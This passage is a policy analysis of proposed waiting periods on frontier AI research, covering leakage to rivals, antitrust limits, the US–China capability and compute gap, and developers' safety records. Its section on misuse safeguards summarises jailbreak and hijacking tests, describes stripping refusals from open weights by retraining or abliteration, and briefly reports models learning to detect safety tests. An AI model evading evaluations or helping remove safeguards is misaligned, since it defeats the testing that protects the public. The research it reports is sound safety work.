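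Rivals' releases during a hold are also hard to interpret. R&D World cites a pace of one frontier release every 49 days. At that pace, a given company has about a 29% chance of releasing a model in a particular two-week period. With three rivals, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%, and over six weeks it is almost certain. A rival's release during a hold would therefore be likely even if the hold changed nothing. To find leakage, a researcher would have to show that the rival released its model earlier, or improved it more, than planned.

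The summer pauses are a particularly poor test of this because OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back. Neither was competing against its closest rival at full speed. Anthropic also didn't disclose its pause until it had resumed most of the work, so its rivals had little chance to respond while the pause lasted. And since both companies acted after alarming break-ins, it would be hard to tell whether customers left because of the break-ins or because of a delay.

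Timing also makes the commercial effect of a training pause hard to measure. Customers lose nothing when the pause begins. The effect comes months later, if the next model is late or worse than a competitor's, and by then many other things have changed. For the delay that began in November, it will not be possible to compare the next model with its competitors until well into 2027.

The holds show that a leading developer can stop part of its work for a few weeks without an obvious collapse in its business. That undercuts the strongest version of the companies' claim, that none of them can slow down alone at all without serious harm. But the holds are weak evidence about a wait of 60 or 90 days after every major model, because the losses might build up and rivals could plan around a delay they knew was coming.

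### Binding every American developer

Most of the summer's pauses ended when the company decided it had dealt with the problem. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, roughly agrees with that approach. She argued that pacing is about giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards and doesn't have to mean a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But a company under commercial pressure also decides how much time is enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses a good first step but wanted pacing that was predictable, verifiable and the same for all frontier developers.

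A national law would provide that, and it would reduce domestic leakage. Suppose a company holds back a new model for 60 days and loses 100 business customers, 90 to American rivals with newer models and 10 to foreign developers. If every American developer has to observe the same wait, most of those 90 have no reason to leave, because no American competitor can offer them a newer model. A few might go to a foreign developer, so the law could slightly increase leakage abroad while removing most of it at home. Much the same applies to investors and to engineers who want to work with the most advanced models.

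The law would also cover companies whose leaders don't believe in pacing. Meta would have to follow it whatever Zuckerberg thought, though his views would affect how hard Meta lobbied against it.

Some competition would remain. Anthropic's own 14-day rule applies to models that advance the frontier. If Congress used the same test, a company that was behind could train a model only as good as the leader's existing one and use it for research immediately, while the leader waited to use something better. The follower would close some of the gap without breaking the rule, which would make the leader's position less secure even without any leakage. Congress could avoid this by making each developer wait whenever a model was significantly better than its own previous one, but that would also slow down companies that pose less risk.

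### Why the companies can't simply agree among themselves

Rival developers could agree to wait together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that fix prices or limit output. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to keep new models out of their research for 60 days, they would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. A customer could sue, arguing that this limits output, and could collect three times their losses if they won.

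A good motive may not be enough to defend an agreement between AI companies to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society said that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled. The government accused the carmakers of slowing down at the public's expense, whereas AI companies would be doing so to protect the public, but both kinds of agreement limit how fast competitors improve their products.

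Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination on pacing were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", mentioned antitrust as one difficulty in coordinating a slowdown. Common safety standards are usually easier to defend than a limit on speed, because companies can compete freely once they meet them. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would bind them all. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this when they endorsed the employees' statement.

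A company can wait unconditionally without any agreement, and its rivals may independently decide to copy it. Altman was therefore right that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. The legal risk grows when each company makes its own restraint depend on the other's. Yet this mutual dependence sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it is close to what Anthropic offered in June when it said it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did. The kind of waiting with the least legal risk therefore also seems to do the least to reassure a worried competitor.

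Congress could exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law, but an exemption couldn't make Meta or xAI join. It would also let the largest developers choose the length of the wait and perhaps its terms for newcomers, which is close to what Sacks fears. A law that imposed the waiting period directly would need no exemption, because companies that separately obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other.

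## Would a waiting period in the United States let Chinese developers catch up?

A law that made every American developer wait would not bind Chinese developers. By most estimates, their best models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes would set American developers back about two months by the time AI can take over AI research, and perhaps twice that later on, so it would probably narrow the lead without ending it. But the lead is hard to measure, and subtracting the delay from it is misleading if some of China's progress comes from American models, because delaying those models could slow Chinese developers too.

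### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the gap between American and Chinese models on a given day as the time since an American model first beat the best Chinese model's score. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, so the gap reached 14 months. That was the largest gap between 2023 and early 2026. The smallest was four months and the average was seven.

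With this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model in August that matches the best American model of January, making the gap seven months. If no better Chinese model comes out before October, the gap reaches nine months, even if Chinese developers have made steady progress.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method from school exams called item response theory. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is

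1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

In May, CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI scores models by finding the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every additional 200 points of ability roughly triples its odds. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro had an even chance of solving it.

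DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look only two months behind. In CAISI's testing, V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can train for public tests, on purpose or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results.

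In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to eliminate the American lead. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that K3 launched only 37 days after Fable 5 and 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, but doubts that it had caught up.

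A week after K3's release, British and American government testers found that it was far behind the best American models in one important area, cyber capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They asked models to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best American models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

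Estimates also differ because they use different units. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. A small percentage gap can still correspond to a long delay. If both countries' models score above 90% on an old test, they look almost equal even if they are far apart on harder work.

Estimates of a lag in months can differ even when they use the same index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been 8 points behind the best closed ones on average, which Epoch AI converts to four months. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. The figures can differ partly because the frontier moves in jumps. If American developers gained their last 8 points in four months, a rival 8 points behind is four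 months behind, but it may need much longer to gain those points.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. On cybersecurity alone, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a gap of six to seven months for these models.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
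|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, 2023 to early 2026 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | Open-weight models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months |
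| Mantell and Stewart | Open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for Chinese ones because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight. That may be changing, since some Chinese developers now withhold the weights of their best models.

The gap between American and Chinese models may have grown since the summer. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 166. In early December, a contributor to the Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026) asked in *美国大模型为何再度领先* why American models were ahead again, and Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as much as nine months.

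All these estimates compare released models. A waiting period on research would apply to models that developers use internally, and nobody outside the companies can compare those well.

### The gap in chips

The American lead in compute is much larger. Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought puts it at about 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at about 10 to 1. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The estimates may differ partly because of how they count smuggled and rented chips.

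The amount of AI compute that the world adds each quarter doubles about every nine months. If China's total grew at that rate, it would need a little over three doublings, or nearly two and a half years, to grow ninefold and reach today's American level, and by then the United States would have far more.

The difference between companies can be even larger. In one recent year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers have made up for some of this gap by using their chips efficiently. Following is also cheaper than leading, because a follower already knows which ideas worked.

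The United States maintains the gap partly through export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. China's own chip production is not close to replacing the supply these controls block. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cited an analysis of company plans which projects that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

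The most advanced chip factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine circuits with short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and China can't buy them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, therefore gets fewer usable chips from each wafer, and that those chips are slower. China also struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

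Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic replies that China began investing heavily in chips years before the controls and still can't make enough. That is a fair point about the next two or three years, which matter most for a waiting period, but a weaker one about the 2030s.

### What Chinese developers get from the United States

How much Chinese developers would gain from an American waiting period depends on where their progress comes from. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) splits that progress into two parts. One part comes from Chinese chips, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, spying, staff who return from American companies, and the use of American models in Chinese research. Chinese developers also buy American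 reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks that models train on.

Chinese developers have substantial resources of their own. Even Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, calls the talent at Chinese laboratories world-class and says China has plenty of data and cheap energy.

There is good evidence that advanced chips are being smuggled into China, though the total amount is uncertain. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. The two figures may overlap. Chinese developers have also rented American chips in other countries, a practice that the November rule on remote access now restricts.

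Distilling a model means asking it a very large number of questions, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher, who said distillation was a shortcut that lets Chinese laboratories avoid building their own supply of training data, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called it a "back door". Anthropic has an incentive to emphasize the practice because it competes with these laboratories and sells the models they copy, but the Chinese sources are harder to dismiss.

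Theft could matter more than either, because a thief who copied a model's parameters would get everything the developer had learned from training it. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study as evidence that American laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state.

Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open-weight models. This is weak evidence about who is ahead, since a company may choose a slightly weaker model because it is cheap and easy to alter.

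Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from each source. One clue is that Kimi K3 is weak at cyberattacks, which The Decoder suggests may be due to distillation. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a developer that distils them would find few good examples to learn from. If so, K3's cyber skills are closer to what Moonshot can achieve without American help. This evidence is weak, though, because K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark and Moonshot may have put less work into hacking.

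### If the leader slows, do the followers slow too?

tilmanr and Schaeffer think the important question is what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. A Chinese developer that learns from American models has less to learn when those models improve more slowly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, make the same argument and add that there would be less worth stealing, because American companies would also have worse algorithms.

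Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and then halves its pace for a year, making six months of progress. Chinese developers normally make twelve months of progress in a year, half from their own work and half from borrowing others' work.

| What happens to the borrowed half | Chinese progress in the year | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| It continues as before | 12 months | 1 month |
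| It slows in proportion to American progress | 9 months | 4 months |
| The United States cuts it off | 6 months | 7 months |

The split is invented, but the last row shows why tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation, which they think plausibly has a large influence on Chinese capabilities and is relatively fixable. American companies could watch for suspicious accounts and share what they find, and Congress could make the practice clearly illegal. In the example, stopping distillation completely would let the United States halve its pace for a year without losing any of its lead.

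The argument has some weak points, starting with timing. A developer seven months behind still has seven months of American work to copy, so it wouldn't run out of material as soon as American developers slowed down. A wait of 60 to 90 days might have almost no effect on Chinese progress until the next generation of models. Amodei's rule would also let a company keep selling its newest model while waiting to use it for research, so Chinese developers could keep distilling that model throughout the wait. A delay before release would do more to limit what they could copy, though it would hurt the American developer more.

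Another problem is that some of the American help doesn't depend on how fast American models improve. A smuggled Nvidia chip is just as useful to Moonshot while Anthropic waits. Chinese developers may also respond to a shortage of material by doing more of their own research. The TMTPost contributor, discussing how distillation is becoming harder, concludes that China needs a self-contained research system.

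So the borrowed half would probably slow less than in the second row, but some of it would likely slow. The first row, which critics of a waiting period usually have in mind, is the worst case unless Chinese developers speed up in response.

### How many months a wait would cost

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, has estimated how much different waiting periods would delay two milestones. One is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best people at AI research and can fully automate it. The other is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

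Lifland reports that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, like the one Anthropic has adopted, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if developers kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay has an effect of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock similarly estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

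These are the middle values of wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait also assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so the actual delay could well be shorter.

The effect builds up because developers use each model to help build the next. Suppose research is a quarter slower with the older model than with the new one. During a 75-day wait, a developer loses about 19 days of research, so its next model arrives 19 days late. That model then has its own wait, which adds another 19 days of delay. The developer is 75 days behind where it would have been after four generations, and 150 days behind after eight.

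On these assumptions, the total delay equals one full wait after four generations and two after eight. Lifland estimates similar delays, roughly one wait for the superhuman researcher and a bit less than two for white-collar work. If each new model were a much better researcher than the last, every wait would add more delay. The pretraining delay adds so little partly because it happens only once.

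Subtracting the delays from the U.S. lead shows roughly how much of it would remain if Chinese developers kept the same pace and the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

| Lead without a wait | Left when AI can automate AI research | Left when AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | From half a month ahead to 1 month behind |
| 7 months | 5 months | 2 to 3.5 months |
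| 8 months | 6 months | 3 to 4.5 months |

The United States could wait as proposed and stay ahead if its lead is seven or eight months, but with a lead of four it could fall behind during the later stage. That may be the worst time to lose the lead, because AI would be far more powerful by then and progressing much faster, so each month of lead would matter more than it does now. Lifland would still prefer a longer wait, because he thinks two months is too short to make much difference to safety.

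### The case that the United States can afford it

Parrack thinks the real American advantage is compute, and that the few months' lead in research matters much less. He would slow research, for example by capping the compute that companies devote to it, while they continued to sell and use AI.

His central estimate is that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally good. Research speeds up by less than compute because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If speed grows as a power *a* of compute, then

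3.5^*a* = 1.9, so *a* = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

Research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so doubling a developer's compute would make its research about 43% faster. An American developer could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese developer, its lead would grow.

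A waiting period limits which models researchers may use but not their chips. If using the older model makes research a quarter slower, the American developer's speed during the wait drops from 1.9 times its rival's to about 1.4 times. On these figures, its lead would still grow.

This estimate seems too high. If American developers really made progress 1.9 times as fast, the gap should have grown by nearly a month every month, but it has mostly stayed between four and fourteen months since 2023. The discrepancy may be partly because the compute advantage matters more now that AI does more of the research. The exponent may also be too high. With *a* at 0.3, the same 3.5-fold compute advantage would make research only 1.5 times as fast. Or Chinese developers may be making up the difference by copying, as we would expect if tilmanr and Schaeffer are right. If copying is the reason, the United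 States can benefit from its extra speed only by making copying harder.

Parrack has two other arguments that don't depend on the exponent. One is that haste has already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. That is plausible, but a company that waits can still have accidents, and the evidence comes mostly from one developer.

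The other argument is that, with nine times the compute, the United States could run roughly nine times as many AI workers as China even if the models were equal. If China put half its compute into research and one American developer matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5). If four American developers each matched it, the United States would have 14 times as much left. This is a real advantage in a long economic or military competition, but it would help less if one much better model could find a flaw that all the others had missed.

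Parrack lists three objections, and they aren't equally serious.

Chinese developers might pool their compute while American developers didn't. If three Chinese developers of equal size combined their chips, the American developer's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its research would be only about 8% faster than theirs. A fourth partner would put the Chinese group ahead. But the chips would be in different places, which makes a single large training run difficult, and rival companies rarely merge their research quickly. American companies could also pool compute if they had to, although they would need the government's help because of antitrust law.

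Another objection is that export controls might fail during a waiting period. If Chinese developers doubled their compute and American developers didn't, the American research advantage would drop from 1.9 to about 1.3. Failed controls would hurt the United States with or without a waiting period, so this is mainly an argument for enforcing them. But the United States would have less time to react if it had already used up some of its lead.

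The last objection, that the United States might lose its lead by accident, is the hardest to answer. At 1.9 times China's speed, the United States could recover from being one month behind in about five weeks. But this assumes that both sides have equally good AI, and if China had pulled ahead, it would also have better AI researchers. American officials might also be late to notice that they had fallen behind, because they can test only the models that Chinese developers release.

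### How the lead could vanish

Anthropic's *2028* describes two possible futures that differ mainly because of American policy on chips and on the copying of models through distillation. In the first, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls and stops most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing, so China doesn't get similar abilities until 2029 or 2030. In the second, smuggling, distillation and the use of overseas data centres continue, and the United States allows more chip sales. In that case, Chinese models are only a few months behind.

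Anthropic agrees with Parrack that an advantage in compute compounds, because compute produces better algorithms as well as bigger models. But in the second scenario, the United States has far more chips and still gains little from them, because Chinese developers get the results of American research through distillation and China adopts its slightly weaker AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Fast adoption also counts against Parrack's point about AI workers, since more chips help only if companies and governments find good uses for them.

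The paper is a policy argument from Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker Chinese competition. Its figure of 12 to 24 months is a goal that the company thinks may be possible. The paper came out in May, before Amodei proposed a waiting period. Since then, the new rule on remote access has closed part of one route that Anthropic worried about in the paper.

The gap between the two scenarios is at least several months and could be more than a year and a half. By Lifland's estimates, a 60 to 90 day wait would set US developers back about two to five months. So if Anthropic is roughly right, US action on smuggling and distillation will affect the country's lead more than the waiting period will. The United States could lose most of its lead even without a wait, and it could impose one and still end up further ahead than it is today if it enforced the controls better.

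Anthropic also warns that a close race would pressure companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Supporters of a waiting period therefore have reason to care about the American lead, because politicians might repeal the rule as soon as a Chinese model seemed close to catching up.

### Spending the lead

If the US lead over Chinese developers is worth having partly because it gives time for safety work, regulators could base the length of the waiting period on the size of that lead. They would decide on a minimum lead to keep at all times and let the wait use up only the time beyond it.

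If the reserve is three months, a measured lead of seven months leaves a budget of four. On Lifland's estimates, each day of waiting shortens the lead by about a day by the time AI can automate AI research, so a 90-day wait would fit with a month to spare. With a four-month lead, only a 30-day wait would fit, and with a three-month lead, none would. If regulators wanted the reserve to last until AI could do nearly all white-collar work, the longest possible wait would be about 70 days with a seven-month lead and 17 days with a four-month lead. Amodei's proposal already lets an agency lengthen the wait substantially. With a budget, the agency would also know when to shorten it.

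Lifland and colleagues suggest something similar for limits on research compute. The government would measure frontier models with an index like Epoch AI's, preferably with some private tests, and adjust the limits based on the results. Under another of their proposals, companies could use for AI research only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If China is less than nine months behind, its newest open-weight model would be better than the newest American model that researchers could legally use. Researchers could download the Chinese model, so the rule would have to cover foreign models too.

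The budget for a wait depends on how the gap is measured, and DeepSeek V4 Pro looked two months behind on some tests and eight on others. With a three-month reserve, a two-month gap leaves no time for a wait, while an eight-month gap leaves five months. Regulators would need to choose the tests in advance, keep some private, and probably average the gap over several months so that a single release like Kimi K3 didn't immediately end a wait.

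Both sides would also have reasons to distort the figure. Chinese developers could hold back their best models to keep their American rivals waiting, and American companies could exaggerate Chinese progress to shorten the wait. Tying the limit to compute would avoid some of this, because large data centres are harder to hide than a model's abilities. Parrack's suggestion of using about twice as much compute for research as China does is one such rule, though it would not account for a Chinese developer that had made an unexpected discovery or stolen one.

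Lifland argues that if China refused an agreement, the United States should use nearly all of its lead, developing AI as slowly as it can without losing while trying to slow China down. That gives the most time for safety but leaves almost no room for error in measuring the gap. Theft is a danger under any of these rules, because copying a model's parameters could erase a seven-month lead in a day. The first weeks of a wait might therefore be best spent on security.

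## Are the developers who would gain less cautious?

The objection to a unilateral waiting period depends heavily on rivals being less careful, but critics seldom say what that means. They could mean that a developer has weak safeguards against misuse, such as someone using its model to break into a hospital's computers, that it does little to keep control of its own AI systems, or that the government behind it would put powerful AI to worse uses. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

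The comparison has to include American companies too, since they are the likeliest to gain if Anthropic waits alone.

### Grades for the companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collected public documents, test results and survey answers up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute then averaged the grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2.

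| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.AI (China) | 0.88 (D−) | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 (D−) | F | D− | F |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 (F) | D− | D | F |
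| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese ones about 0.7, so the critics' premise holds on average. But the drop from Anthropic to xAI is about twice the gap between those averages. Customers who left Anthropic for xAI during a wait would move to a company graded lower than Z.AI or Alibaba. Z.AI and Alibaba also did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and real incidents.

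The grades partly measure openness. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and Z.AI was the only Chinese company to answer its survey. The institute didn't grade Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. No one can convert these grades into *k*, the danger of a rival's work relative to the same amount of work done at home, because a company with half of Anthropic's score isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

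Chinese developers disclose less about their safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could find published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch. The companies may have tested others privately. Because the count goes back to 2021, it is also weak evidence of how they treat their strongest models today.

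In June, none of the three Chinese companies in the index had a published safety framework, meaning a policy for finding and handling severe risks. DeepSeek published one on 3 December. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes a framework that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers, and sets out how the company approves a release. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows yet whether the company will delay a model because of the policy. American frameworks also have a mixed record on delaying models, and the index's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause.

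### Safeguards against misuse

The evidence that Chinese developers are less cautious is strongest on misuse. In 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek models gave harmful help in 95 to 100% of tests and the American ones in 5 to 12%.

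A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. It refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of the public attacks succeeded.

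But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws, without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks either.

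In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.AI's next model 64 to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but their result fits what the two governments found in earlier Chinese models.

Chinese developers also differ among themselves. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the research group Neo Research got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards with a three-year-old jailbreak. The same jailbreak failed on models from Alibaba and Moonshot.

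So for misuse, *k* is probably above 1 when work moves from a leading American developer to a Chinese one. Its size depends a good deal on whether the Chinese developer publishes its model's weights (its parameters).

### Why an open-weight release can't be undone

A closed model stays on its developer's computers, so the developer can add a filter overnight, ban a customer, or switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

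None of this works once a developer has published the weights. Anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't delete it or make its owner install a safer version. The owner can also remove the safeguards. Some people briefly retrain the model on examples of harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Others use a method called abliteration, in which they find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edit the weights to suppress it. CAISI therefore treats its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

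Hardware only slightly limits who can run these models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the parameters take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight data-centre chips. Kimi K3 is almost nine times as large, so few individuals could run it, though a criminal group might rent enough chips.

For an open-weight model, the time before release is the developer's only chance to correct a mistake. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay before, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic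 are stricter with their most capable hacking models, which organisations must register to use.

Z.AI's hold was real caution, but Fasano and colleagues ran their tests after the hold ended and still found the safeguards easy to bypass. They also report that in April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks by itself, to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than six months later, GLM-5.3 offered strong abilities of the same kind to anyone. The restriction delayed public access to such abilities by a few months, which was useful because defenders had work to do in that time.

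Open weights also have benefits, including for safety. Defenders can run the models privately, and outside researchers can examine them without the developer's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 to test it. American companies publish some weights too, but generally not for their best models.

Beijing could stop these releases, but Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials have so far judged the risk acceptable. Open models win China goodwill and users abroad, and they suit companies that lack the chips to serve everyone themselves. He thinks officials might change their minds after a cyber disaster or a demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen.

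Chinese officials are considering limits on access to the country's best models. In July the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing overseas access, with options as strict as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover deploying overseas any model that contains restricted technology, but would exempt network access to models that stay on the company's own computers. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, called this "not the end of open weight". If the controls kept the strongest weights in China, they would remove much of the extra misuse risk from Chinese models, although Beijing's main motive seems to be protecting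 its technology.

### What Chinese law requires before release

China, unlike the United States, already has a compulsory hold before release. Under rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, these requirements cover most chatbots.

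A technical standard issued in 2024, which later became a national standard, requires the company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, covering 31 risks such as subversion, discrimination and breach of privacy. The company tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. Officials can run their own tests. The rules set no fixed waiting time, but an employee of one Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had passed on its second attempt and that the process took months.

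A delay like that could be longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes, but it comes at a different stage and has a different purpose. The rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model and use it the same day to help build the next one, which is the step Amodei wants to delay.

China's AI rules focus most on political content. Webster calls the rules for AI services hosted in China unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. The 2024 standard listed the risks that models might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons as things for developers to watch for, but it included no test for any of them. It is also unclear whether the registration rules apply to a company that only posts weights online. After Kimi K3 came out, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* asked whether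 Beijing had any way to catch a dangerous model before its developer published the weights.

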